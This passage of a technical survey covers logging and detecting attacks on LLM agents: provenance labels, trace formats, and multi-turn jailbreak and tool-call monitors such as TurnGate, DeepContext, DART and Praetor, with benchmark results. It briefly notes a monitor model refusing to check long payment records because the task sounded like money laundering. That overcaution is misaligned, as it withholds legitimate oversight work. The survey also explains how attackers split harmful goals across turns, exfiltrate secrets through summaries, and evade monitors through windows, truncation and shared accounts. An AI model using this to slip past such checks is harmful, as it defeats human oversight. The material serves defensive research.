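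Each identifier links a different part of the chain. If the application doesn't record that session four loaded note m8, summary.md has no known source. It gets the default label for a new document, "internal", and Friday's upload looks like ordinary documentation sent to a monitoring service. The log still contains seven of the eight events, but they no longer link the password to the outside address.

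Many applications run every request under one service account, here devops-agent, so the tool logs show that account instead of the user's identifier. Events e3 to e8 can still be connected through the data passed between them, but e1 and e2 cannot. The attacker used the audit and the table layout to learn where to look, but nothing from them went into the summary, so only the user identifier connects e1 and e2 to the theft. An attacker can deliberately break that link by using several accounts.

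Timestamps help put events in order, but they are a poor substitute for parent identifiers. If the clock on the file server runs three minutes fast, the agent appears to read the summary after uploading it. If two users are working at 16:05, the defender can't tell from the time alone whose request caused the upload. With the parent field, the defender can settle both questions without relying on a clock. Where a tool records no parent, the defender has to rely on synchronised clocks and matching arguments, as AgentSight does.

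### Labels that survive a summary

Hashes can confirm that the summary written on Wednesday is the same file that the agent read on Friday. They can't trace the password from the configuration file into the summary, because the summary is a different text and has a different hash. To follow the data through rewriting, the system has to label the data and pass the label on to any text derived from it.

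The cautious rule is that a model's output inherits the labels of everything that was in the context window when the model wrote it. If the window holds items x_1 to x_n and the output is y, then

L(y) = L(x_1) ∪ L(x_2) ∪ … ∪ L(x_n)

where L stands for the set of labels and ∪ combines the sets. The rule has to cover the whole window because ordinary logs don't show which passages the model drew on. A record that a memory entry was loaded proves that it could have affected the answer, not that it did.

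This approach produces a lot of unnecessary labels. Once the agent has read one password, everything it writes for the rest of that session counts as secret, including a note that the server is working again. The application could remove the label when a search finds no copy of the password in the output, but that search would miss a password that the agent had encoded or split in two. A person could approve each removal instead, but that is practical only if such requests are fairly rare.

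### What a model's written reasoning can show

Some models write out a plan or a chain of reasoning before they act, but a log of this text may not show the actual reason for the action. OWASP warns that such text is "model output, not guaranteed internal computation". The same caution applies to AgentSight's "intent stream", which consists of the prompts and responses captured between the agent and the model.

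The agent's stated reasoning is still worth keeping. If the agent planned to restart a server and its next tool call reads a password file, the mismatch is a reason to look closer. A match is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. In session five, the agent might accurately write that it is sending documentation to a monitoring service, as the user asked, and the password would still leave the system. A log should therefore store stated reasoning in its own field, apart from the tool call and its result, so that nobody later mistakes an explanation for an observed event.

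### Who holds which records

Normally, no single organisation has the complete joined table. In a common arrangement, one company provides the model, another runs the agent, and a third operates a tool that the agent calls over the internet.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, responses, proposed tool calls, results sent back to the model, customer account | Processes and files on the customer's machines; the person behind a shared key |
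| Company running the agent | Users, sessions, memory, documents, permissions, its own systems | The same attacker's activity at other companies; events inside outside tools |
| Tool operator | Requests received, credentials used, changes in its own service | The conversation that led to the request |
| Attacker only | Notes, plans, links between accounts, practice on a private copy | – |

The model provider receives requests from all its customers, so if one person uses accounts at several companies to ask for parts of the same harmful task, only the provider receives every part. However, it may not be able to tell which person sent each request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, customers have been able to group their usage by workspace, access key, and the user or service account behind each request since October 2026. If a company sends a thousand employees' requests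 through one service account, that breakdown shows only the shared account, not the individual employees.

The company running the agent is best placed to assemble the DevOps log because it holds the memory note, the summary file and the permissions. That changes when the provider also hosts the agent, because the agent's loop then runs on the provider's machines. Anthropic now exports traces from its model interface and its hosted agents to customers' own monitoring systems (Anthropic, *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform*, 2026). *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that the feature entered public beta in October.

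The tool operator may hold the only proof of what finally happened. If the outside address in session five belongs to a real monitoring service, that service's log can show who downloaded the file. The company would have to ask for the log, and a shared request identifier would make the right entry much easier to find.

None of the three companies can access the attacker's own notes, and if the attacker runs an open model on a private computer, no provider has a log of that use either.

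### The state of the common format

Records are easier to join when different programs use the same names for the same fields. OpenTelemetry represents each operation as a span with a start, an end and a parent. Spans from one request share an identifier and form a trace. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard names for model calls and agent actions.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions cover much of what the joined log needs. The project's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists fields for the agent, the conversation and the response, though it requires the conversation identifier only when one is available. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) describes further fields for retrieval, memory operations and tool runs. It also describes a way to pass the trace identifier through MCP, so that a tool on another server can record its work in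 the same trace. If the tool's operator doesn't support this, the trace stops at the company's boundary.

The format is not settled. The project moved the AI conventions into their own repository in June 2026, and on 4 December everything in it was still marked "Development", so field names can change (Holloran, 2026, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*). The MCP conventions arrived in version 1.39 and the retrieval span in version 1.40, according to a timeline by the database company Greptime (2026). Software that followed version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep producing the old fields until its owner opts in to the new ones, so two programs can both comply with OpenTelemetry but describe the same agent differently.

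Someone also has to add the code that produces spans with the standard names. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial engineering work for each new agent framework. The project is testing whether AI agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the results.

Holloran explains that the conventions leave out prompts, responses and tool arguments unless the operator turns them on. This default can leave the records too incomplete for security use. A company that keeps it would know that the DevOps agent called a file-reading tool but not which file it read.

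The other setting is sampling. Many teams keep only a fraction of their traces to save money, which is adequate for measuring average delay. If a system keeps each trace independently with probability p, the chance of keeping all five DevOps sessions is p^5. That is about 3% at p = 0.5 and one in 100,000 at p = 0.1. Security records should bypass this sampling, at least for tool calls, memory operations and permission decisions.

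### Coverage in a current product

Microsoft's Defender XDR, an example of what a large company can buy today, collects security events from a company's computers and cloud services. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) describes its coverage as of November. The product monitors agents that customers build with several Microsoft tools, agents from other makers that use Microsoft's development kit, and some agents that run on employees' computers. Each managed agent has its own identity in the company directory, with named owners and a sign-in history, which addresses the problem of many agents sharing one account.

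Microsoft's *Configure Defender Advanced Hunting queries for agent activity* explains that analysts can search individual tool calls, model calls and MCP actions. Microsoft keeps usage history, verdicts on malicious prompts and security alerts in separate tables, so analysts connect them with queries. In *Hunt for AI Agent activity with Agent Info*, Van den Daele provides a query that matches agents in one table to their actions in another through a shared observability identifier. The query can't match an agent to its actions if either table lacks that identifier.

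Scalzi also lists several limits. Monitoring may require an extra licence. The agent coverage excludes Microsoft's own Copilot assistants, whose activity goes to a different audit system. On employees' computers, the product supports four named agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, and this feature is only in beta. Administrators must turn on a separate setting to collect prompt excerpts.

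Any log of permission checks should distinguish "approved" from "no answer". Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm of independent analysts, reported that agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio could ask an outside security service to check each tool call, but assumed approval and went ahead if no answer came in time. Microsoft may have changed this since. When agents behave this way, an attacker who can slow the checking service down can get unchecked calls treated as approved.

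### Full text, hashes and redaction

Logging the complete input to every model call takes up far more space than the conversation itself, because an agent usually sends the model the whole history again at each step. If every step adds c tokens, the logged inputs for n steps come to

c + 2c + … + nc = c · n(n + 1)/2

If each record stores the agent's full context, a run of 50 steps that each add 2,000 tokens fills the log with 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. Storing each new piece of text once and listing its hash in every later record reduces the text from about 10 MB to 0.4 MB at four bytes per token, plus a small amount for the hashes.

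Privacy is often the harder problem. Prompts can contain medical details, customer names and passwords, and Holloran notes that a company's tracing service probably has looser access controls than its database. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel-booking agent that books a flight correctly while its log stores the customer's full card number and security code. Storing such data can make the log a more attractive target for attackers than the system it was meant to protect.

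Keeping only hashes reduces this exposure, but then nobody can search the log by meaning or read what a prompt asked for. An investigator can identify a retrieved document from its hash only if the company still has that version of the document. Hashing also offers little secrecy for short, predictable values, because anyone can hash all 10,000 possible four-digit codes and look for the match. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

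Redaction removes the sensitive parts of a record and keeps the rest readable. Replacing the database password with the same placeholder, such as SECRET-17, in every record preserves the evidence that the same password appeared in the configuration file and the upload, which deleting it would remove. This works only when the redaction program detects the password, which is more likely in a configuration file than in the middle of a paragraph. Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking the share of known sensitive fields that the system masks before saving, and investigating any fall, but this measure leaves out secrets that nobody labelled.

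A reasonable compromise is to keep identifiers, hashes and permission decisions for every event, and to hold the full text in a separate store that few people can open. Keeping all the text for a limited period preserves the evidence of a slow attack, provided the period is longer than the attack. Saving money by discarding the text of events that look harmless can lose that evidence, because the decision to discard is itself stateless. The audit in session one looks harmless on Monday, so its text would be gone by Friday, when the upload gives someone a reason to read it.

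## Detecting harmful intent that builds up within one conversation

Within one session, the defender has most of the records that were hard to join in the DevOps case. The turns share an identifier, arrive in order and are available as text. The difficulty is judging when a series of individually acceptable questions adds up to something the system shouldn't supply.

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the precursor materials of an explosive, then about reaction conditions, and later about purification. Each question might come from a chemistry student, so a filter can't recognize the intent from any one of them. Other attackers send one complete jailbreak after another, rewording it after each refusal. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as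 a separate problem because a filter can judge each of those attempts by itself.

### Four ways to use the history

| Design | What the monitor uses at each turn | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread everything | The whole conversation so far | Loses nothing, and an ordinary language model can do it without training | Slow and costly in long conversations |
| Carry a compact state | The new turn and a fixed-size summary of earlier ones | Costs the same at turn 50 as at turn 2 | Whatever the summary drops is gone |
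| Encode turns separately | One stored list of numbers per turn, all compared together | Encodes each turn once and can still compare early turns with late ones | Needs many labelled conversations for training |
| Read internal activations | Numbers inside the model that is answering | Adds little computing | Needs access to the model's internals |

The simplest compact state is a single number. In the system that Li, Liu and colleagues built, one component adds up the risk scores of all messages so far and gives older ones less weight. Leaving out a final rescaling, this amounts to

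s_t = λ · s_(t−1) + r_t

where r_t is the risk score of the current message and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old evidence fades. Suppose λ is 0.9 and scores run from 0 to 1. A harmless conversation that averages 0.1 per message climbs towards 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, as much as one message with the highest possible score. An attacker who follows a suspicious message with 20 bland ones cuts its weight to 0.9^20, or about 12%.

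*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis showing that averaging per-turn risk scores is inherently insufficient. If every question in the explosives example deserves a low score, no weighting of those scores can reveal the danger of combining them. The state has to include some information about what the user has asked and learned.

### Rereading the requests at every step

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, first posted in 2025 and later presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, made rereading look easy. It introduced DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks covering agent work, image generation and question answering. Each task comes with a version split into harmless-looking steps. Without a monitor, the split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o.

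The proposed monitor is a small language model with a carefully written prompt. It judges the first request alone, then the first two together, then the first three, and so on, so it can intervene before the last step. It reached a 93% defence success rate and outperformed Llama Guard 4, a content-filtering model, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. It reportedly cut cost by 90% and latency by 50%. The monitor also remained effective when the attacker mixed in large numbers of random tasks. The study concludes that guarding against such attacks is "surprisingly easy".

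GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the two comparison models from early 2025, so we can infer little about current models from the 87%. The 93% needs more careful interpretation, because Shen and colleagues later ran a sequential monitor of this type on harder data and got much worse results. With GPT-5.2, the monitor missed 41.2% of harmful dialogues and blocked 35.2% of harmless ones. With the small open model Qwen3-4B, it blocked only 10.2% of harmless dialogues but missed 83.1% of harmful ones.

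Differences between the two tests probably explain much of the gap. DecomposedHarm splits each task into requests in advance, whereas the attacker in the later test chose each question after reading the previous answer. The harmless dialogues in the later test also shared the technical vocabulary of the attacks. Shen and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own system, so they had no particular reason to perfect its prompt. Rereading the requests takes little compute and clearly works better than judging each one alone, but the 93% figure doesn't apply to attackers who adapt.

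### Waiting for the reply that completes the harm

A sequential monitor that checks only requests can't measure how much the model has revealed. The same three chemistry questions are harmless unless the model answers with a procedure instead of generalities. The monitor can also miss indirect prompt injection because, as *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out, the attacker never takes a turn in the conversation.

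TurnGate, the monitor that Shen and colleagues published in May 2026, therefore reads the model's draft reply before the user does. It looks for the closure turn, which they define as

t* = the first turn t at which Suff(x_t, g) = 1

Here x_t is the dialogue so far plus the new question and the draft reply, and g is the harmful goal. Suff equals 1 if x_t would give a capable person enough information to achieve g. The monitor should allow every reply before t* and block the one at t*. Because the monitor checks the complete draft, the application can't show the reply word by word as the model writes it.

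To train the monitor, Shen and colleagues needed dialogues with a known closure turn. An attack program started from a harmful goal in chemistry or cybersecurity and tried several next questions, keeping the branches that produced useful answers and backing out of those that met a refusal. After each answer, an evaluator that was given the goal checked whether the information was now sufficient to achieve it. The same program also generated dialogues from matched harmless questions. The dataset has 16,000 dialogues, with 20 runs from each of 400 harmful and 400 harmless starting points.

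Qwen3-4B first learned from turns labelled "pass" or "block". Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for blocking at the closure turn and penalised early blocks, missed closures and interruptions of harmless dialogues. The table shows results for starting points that were not in the training data.

| Monitor | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at closure | Harmless: passed |
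|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-dialogue labels | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% | 60.9% |
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 83.4% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the attacks in time, about half of them earlier than necessary. An early block still stops the attacker, but Shen and colleagues count it as an error because an honest user might have asked the same questions up to that point. Even with its better timing, TurnGate cut off 16.6% of the harmless dialogues. Those dialogues were deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower.

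Most of TurnGate's advantage seems to come from training on labelled turns, since access to the replies doesn't explain the improvement by itself. Without special training, GPT-5.2 missed 78.7% of the attacks when it received the full dialogue and the draft reply, more than when it judged the requests alone. It also blocked fewer harmless dialogues, so a more lenient threshold explains part of the increase in missed attacks.

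That training transfers only partly between subjects. A version trained on chemistry missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for one trained on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version missed 41.2% of the chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8% for the chemistry version.

Attackers also succeed more often when they keep trying. In live tests, where the attack program could change its approach after a block, it succeeded on 26% of goals within one round of five attempts and on nearly 68% within five rounds. The strongest competing monitor in that test let through about 77%. Each block ends the conversation, so a defender who also counts blocks per user could notice this probing well before the fifth round.

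### Encoding turns separately

Many detectors report a single score called F1, which combines two rates. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real attacks. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both rates are high. It also depends on how common attacks are in the test. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of attacks, so it scores 0.59 on a test with 42% attacks and 0.34 on one with 21%. Shen and colleagues use "F1" for a different score, which combines harmless dialogues passed and well-timed blocks, so TurnGate's 0.699 isn't comparable with the scores below.

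In June 2026, Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler described a two-level detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. A small language model first turns each message into a summary vector without seeing the other messages. A second network then compares the summaries and can look back at individual words in any message when a summary isn't enough.

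Reading the turns separately saves computation because a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, compares every token with every other token in its input. For 24 turns of 256 tokens each, one long input requires 6,144² comparisons per layer, or about 38 million. Separate inputs require 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million. The second network adds some computation, but its input is only 25 vectors.

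Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level detector | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2.8% | 0.9394 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 5.8% | 0.8691 as reported; 0.840 from the two rates |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 91.7% | 4.3% | 0.7682 |

The F1 reported for Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't match its reported precision and recall, which give an F1 of 0.840. With that figure, the detector's lead over Opus is about 0.10, rather than the 0.07 in the paper.

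The comparison still favours the detector. It trained on 98,626 labelled conversations, and the harmless ones came largely from the same public collections as those in the test. Hu and colleagues removed duplicates carefully, but the detector had learned what typical harmless chats in those collections look like. The Claude models had no such preparation. The result shows that a small trained model can beat a large general one on familiar kinds of attack, at far lower cost, but not which would do better against a new kind.

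Another experiment gives better evidence that comparing turns helps detection. When Hu and colleagues replaced the detector's second network with a plain average of the turn vectors, recall fell from 92.1% to 75.6% and the false positive rate rose from 2.8% to 4.6%. Both versions used the same small model to read the turns.

The detector was built to classify finished conversations. It could run after every turn, but the published results don't measure how early it would raise an alarm, which matters as much as recall when protecting live conversations.

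### Carrying a compact state forward

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, designed a detector for live use at the security company Highflame. It converts each user message into a vector e_t and uses it to update a stored vector h of 2,048 numbers:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

The vector h̃_t is a proposed new state, computed from the message and the old state. The vector z_t contains values between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each stored number to replace, and ⊙ means multiplication element by element. A network that passes a state from one message to the next is called recurrent. During training, it can learn to compute z_t and h̃_t so that it retains a sign of trouble for many turns and gradually discards small talk. The classifier uses the newest message as well as the state, so that a harmless history doesn't mask one blatant request.

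On 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations, DeepContext reached an F1 of 0.84, with a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.86. That works out to about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the harmless conversations. The best competing detectors reached an F1 of 0.67. DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with 125 for Granite Guardian, one of the larger filtering models.

The harmless conversations were an easy set, drawn from general chat, instruction following and software function calls. They had a median of four turns, while the attacks had seven, so a detector could partly tell them apart by length alone. Some attacks also came from the same collections as the training data, though the samples were different. On average, DeepContext flagged the attacks it caught at turn 4.24. We can't tell how many it flagged in time, because the data doesn't label the turn at which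 each attack succeeded.

Albrethsen and colleagues also tested four other models with the full history and with only the last five turns. None did better with the full history. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.42 with the full history and 0.51 with five turns, and GPT-5 nano scored 0.58 and 0.65. This is consistent with the earlier finding that history improved all nine monitors in a test of decomposition attacks, because that test compared the full history with none. Some context helps, but a model without suitable training may use a long history badly. But an attacker could evade a fixed five-turn window by spreading the questions further apart.

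### Reading changes inside the model

The detectors so far work from text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, a paper from October, instead measure how each new piece of context changes the model that is doing the work. Their system, DART, reads the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing text. After each user message or tool result, it takes the activations at one layer as a vector h. The change caused by segment i is

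δ_i = h_(i+1) − h_i

DART multiplies this change by a fixed direction u, found by comparing harmful and harmless runs, to get a score r_i. It adds up the scores and raises an alarm when the total A_t crosses a threshold:

A_t = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_t = (h_(t+1) − h_0) · u

The sum of the separate scores equals the distance between the model's current state and its starting state, measured along u. The total therefore adds no information about the conversation's history beyond what the model's current activations still reflect. The separate scores are still useful because the largest one points to the segment that probably caused the alarm.

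Ordinary conversations also move the model along u, and small movements add up. Using u unmodified, DART caught only 7% to 40% of attacks on ASEval, a benchmark that hides one or two hostile instructions in otherwise normal agent runs. In many cases the total peaked on the opening message, before the attack began. Wang and colleagues then removed from u the average movement of harmless runs and its main variations, which mostly reflected the position in the conversation and whether text came from a user or a tool. With this change, DART caught 60% to 85% of attacks.

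| | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged | Attack success without → with DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-AgentRisk: harmful task split over user turns | 100% | 12% on average, 0–28% by model | 84% → 25% |
| ASEval: instructions hidden in a normal run | 60–85% | 0% | 97% → 52% |

These results cover six open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each test used 40 harmful and 40 harmless runs per model. With no false alarms in 40 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. The thresholds were set for a false alarm rate of 10%, but the rate reached 28% on Mistral.

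Attacks still succeeded after detection because DART doesn't stop the agent. It adds a reminder that quotes the suspicious segment and asks the agent to reconsider. In separate tests with injected instructions to steal data, the reminder raised attack success against Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%, apparently because the model followed the quoted text. The two main benchmarks count an attack as successful if the final response isn't a refusal, which doesn't prove harm.

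A company can use this method only if it runs the model itself or the provider offers the measurement as a service, since ordinary access to a commercial model returns text but not activations. Each model also needs its own direction and threshold. The measurement takes only 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step.

### Long histories

All four designs have trouble with length. Hu and colleagues' detector keeps only the last 24 turns and cuts each one to 256 tokens, while the longest conversation in their test had 102 turns. Turns in that test averaged about 210 tokens, so many must have exceeded the limit. An attacker could put the important question at the end of a long pasted document, where it would be cut off.

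Monitors that reread everything can fail in a less obvious way. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, took records of an agent that pays a user's debts to friends and padded them with irrelevant email and file searches, up to more than 50,000 tokens. Some records contained a violation, such as a payment to a misspelled address or a large transfer split into three. Each had a harmless counterpart. A monitor rated every record from 1 to 5 for suspicion, and the study measured the gap:

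Δ = mean score of harmful records − mean score of harmless records

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to almost zero in the longest records. Beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes rated harmless records as more suspicious than harmful ones. Lowering the alarm threshold can't fix this, because the scores no longer distinguish the two groups.

The proposed remedy splits the work between two models. One reads the full record and writes a ledger of plain facts, such as who was supposed to receive money and who did. The other sees only the ledger and gives the score. In the longest records, this restored the gap to more than 1.5 points for most types of violation. It also avoided a failure in which Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to check any record under 40,000 tokens for split payments, apparently because the question sounded like a request for help with money laundering.

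Part of the improvement may have come from better instructions. The first model received a separate prompt for each type of violation, telling it which facts to extract, while the ordinary monitor only looked for suspicious behaviour in general. A real defender wouldn't know which violation to expect. The ledger can also lose evidence. When payments were split, the list of transfers was sometimes too neutral for the second model to flag them. The tests used seven Claude models from the 3.5 to 4.5 generations, and newer models may handle 50,000 tokens better. Splitting the work between two models still seems sensible for conversations, where a ledger could list what the user has learned so far and which steps towards a dangerous result are missing.

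### Legitimate conversations that also escalate

Teaching, troubleshooting and research all move from general questions to specific ones, as gradual attacks do. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a version of the detector that compared summaries of turns without referring back to their wording had a false positive rate of 5.1%, nearly double that of the full version. They attribute the extra alarms to harmless instructional conversations. Some of DeepContext's false alarms came from complex function calls, which resemble code injection attempts.

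A detector looks better when its test includes few harmless conversations that are hard to tell from harmful ones. Hu and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 2.8% on a harmless set that was mostly everyday chat with some hard cases added. TurnGate's rate was 16.6% on a set where every harmless dialogue was a hard case. The comparison is rough because the detectors also differ, but a company whose users are chemists or security engineers should expect a rate closer to 16.6%.

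Developers can train detectors on hard benign cases, which are legitimate conversations that closely resemble attacks. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) creates them by changing the purpose of a harmful conversation to defence while keeping its topic and progression. This stops a detector from relying on sensitive words alone. But it could also teach the detector to treat defensive language as a sign of safety, and attackers can easily claim to be defenders.

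### Labels assigned with hindsight

People who label a conversation have usually read it to the end. If the label "attack" then applies to every turn, the detector learns to flag openings that honest users also write. The Qwen3-4B monitor trained on whole-dialogue labels had this problem. It missed few attacks, but it blocked 62.9% of them early and interrupted 39.1% of the harmless dialogues.

Marking the turn where harm occurs is an improvement. TurnGate's data mark the closure turn, and *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks* marks the first turn at which the model fails. But the evaluator for TurnGate knew the attacker's goal, which a deployed monitor has to guess. The closure turn also depends on who is reading the answers. A trained chemist may need only two answers where a beginner would need six, so a label written for a "capable actor" comes too late for an expert and too early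 for a novice.

The datasets in Hu and colleagues' test also define attacks differently. Some include any attempt, and others include only attempts that obtained harmful content. The detector ignores the model's final reply, so it can't distinguish two conversations that differ only in whether the model refused at the end. Some of its apparent errors may therefore be due to inconsistent labels.

### Harm that leaves no trace in the text

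A monitor that reads only the text cannot distinguish a student from an attacker if their conversations are identical. The attacker may also get the last missing piece from a textbook, a new session or another account. The closure turn then never occurs in the dialogue, and TurnGate would be correct, by its own definition, to let every reply through.

With agents, the harm may lie in an action that the conversation hardly mentions. A reply such as "I've shared the report" looks the same whether the recipient is a colleague or a stranger, so the monitor needs to see the tool call as well. Reading the model's activations doesn't solve this problem. When Wang and colleagues tested DART on cases where the agent itself chose a harmful action, with no injected instruction or split-up task, it ranked a harmful case above a harmless one only 65% to 71% of the time for the more capable models. The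 activations for harmful tool calls were similar to those for ordinary ones.

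## Detecting abuse in sequences of tool calls

A program placed between an agent and its tools can read each call before it runs and compare it with earlier calls. It can see details that the conversation may leave out, such as the address in an upload request. Detectors of this kind differ mainly in whether the defender has to supply records of normal work, labelled attacks, or written rules about who may do what with which data.

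They also support different conclusions. An alarm can mean that an action was unusual (an anomaly), that it broke a rule (a policy violation), or that outside content caused the agent to take it. The upload in the DevOps example breaks a rule, but it may not be unusual, because engineers often send reports to monitoring services. Outside content didn't cause it, because the person typing the requests wanted the upload.

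### Models of normal sequences

Research from 1996 showed that short sequences of system calls, a program's requests to the operating system, could characterise the normal behaviour of Unix programs. Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, applied the idea to agents in April. The system, Praetor, compiles records of normal work into a parameterised automaton, which is a map of states joined by permitted tool calls, with limits on the arguments of each call. It builds the map in five steps:

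1. It takes in records that the defender has verified as free of attacks. For a customer-service agent with 15 tools, Dang used 400 records and kept 100 more for testing.
2. It turns each call into a state, made up of the tool's name and the names of up to three tools called just before it. Sending an email after writing a summary is therefore a different state from sending one straight after reading a ticket.
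3. It links two states if one followed the other in the records.
4. It sets limits on the arguments for each link. A number must fall within the recorded range, widened by 5% of the value at each end. A category must match a recorded value exactly. A piece of free text must be close in meaning to the recorded texts, as measured by a small language model. File paths and other sensitive arguments need an exact match.
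5. It deletes states with fewer than three recorded continuations, because one or two examples are too few to set reliable limits.

For the customer-service agent, this took 12 seconds and produced 450 states and 620 links. At run time, a gateway tracks the session's current state s. It allows a call to tool t with arguments p only if both conditions hold:

allow(s, t, p) = link(s, t) exists AND p is within that link's limits

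The session moves to the next state after each call unless the call is blocked. Checking a call takes about 2.2 milliseconds.

Dang tested the system on Agent Security Bench, a public collection of attacks on simulated agents. Each of five attack types was attempted 1,000 times in each of five jobs. Three of the jobs (customer service, operating-system automation and database administration) follow fairly fixed workflows. The comparison system, Aegis, mainly scans each call individually.

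| Attack success in the three structured jobs | No defence | Aegis | Praetor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five attack types | 79.0% | 12.8% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Data theft in several steps | 89.5% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Attacks succeeded more often in the two open-ended jobs, at 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent. The average over all five jobs was 5.6%.

Memory of earlier calls doesn't explain all of this improvement. In customer service, 42% of the blocked data-theft attempts called a tool that never appeared in the normal records, so a list of permitted tools would have stopped them. The share was 15% in operating-system automation, where the order of calls mattered more. The normal records also came from a different public collection, ToolBench, than the attacks did, so the automaton may have rejected some attacks because the two collections use tools differently.

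In another test, Dang wrote 200 attacks that began with three normal calls. Aegis let 75% of them through and Praetor none in the structured jobs. This illustrates the weakness of judging calls separately, but it reveals little about Praetor's accuracy, because the harmful last call had no link in the automaton by design.

### When legitimate work changes

The automaton blocks anything that differs too much from its records, so it also blocks new kinds of legitimate work. Dang measured how often a legitimate task failed because the gateway had blocked a call it needed.

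| Condition | Legitimate tasks that failed |
|---|---|
| Tasks similar to the recorded ones | 2.0% |
| Up to half of the test records paraphrased | At most 4.2% |
| One-fifth of the tools replaced | 24.0% |
| The same new tools, after an update with 350 approved sequences | 3.8% |
| Automaton built from 5,000 records instead of 500 | 0.2% |

The 2.0% figure comes from two failures in 100 tasks, so the true rate could be as high as 7%. Rewording caused little harm, but changing the tools made the system unusable until people had reviewed the new sequences. Dang estimates that the review would take 8.75 hours, at 90 seconds per sequence. Ninety seconds seems short for deciding whether an unfamiliar chain of actions is safe, and mistakenly approving an attacker's sequence adds it to the permitted ones.

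The length of the stored history involves a similar trade-off. When the states included only one preceding tool, all the specially written attacks succeeded. With two preceding tools, 45% succeeded, and with three, none did. With five, the gateway caused 7.1% of legitimate tasks to fail, because longer histories split the same records among more states, each of which appears less often.

The order of calls would reveal little about the DevOps attack. The automaton returns to its initial state in every session, and reading a file before posting it is normal for an agent that sends reports. Joining the five sessions would not help either, because the check on each call depends on only the last four tools. In the four calls before the upload, the agent saved a note, loaded it, wrote the summary and read the summary. It read the configuration file just before those four calls, so the check on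 the upload would not take that read into account.

An exact-match limit on addresses, like any fixed list of approved destinations, could still block the upload. Comparing addresses by similarity would be riskier. When Dang replaced words in malicious arguments with synonyms, 18% of 500 variants passed the similarity check. Exact matching cut this to 0.4%, assuming the operator had listed every sensitive argument.

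An attacker who keeps to the recorded sequences and arguments triggers no alarm. An alarm shows only that behavior differed from the records, so someone still has to find out whether the cause is an attack or a new way of working.

### Learned classifiers over graphs of calls

A classifier trained on harmless and attacked sessions could in principle recognise attacks that use familiar sequences. *MCPShield* (Zavrak, 2026) tested this in May on Model Context Protocol (MCP) traffic. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, contains 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions from 80 tasks. In the attacked sessions, someone had altered the arguments of a tool call, its result, or both.

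Zavrak turned each session into a graph with one node per call. One kind of link joins consecutive calls, and another joins two calls if the start of one's result reappears in the other's arguments. Each node has one of two sets of features:

- **Metadata:** the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the result.
- **Content:** two vectors that represent the meaning of the arguments and of the result.

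The test results depended heavily on how Zavrak divided the data. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test sets, while a task-disjoint split keeps all of a task's sessions in one set. The table gives the AUC for one of the graph networks; random guessing scores 0.5.

| Features | Random split | Task-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

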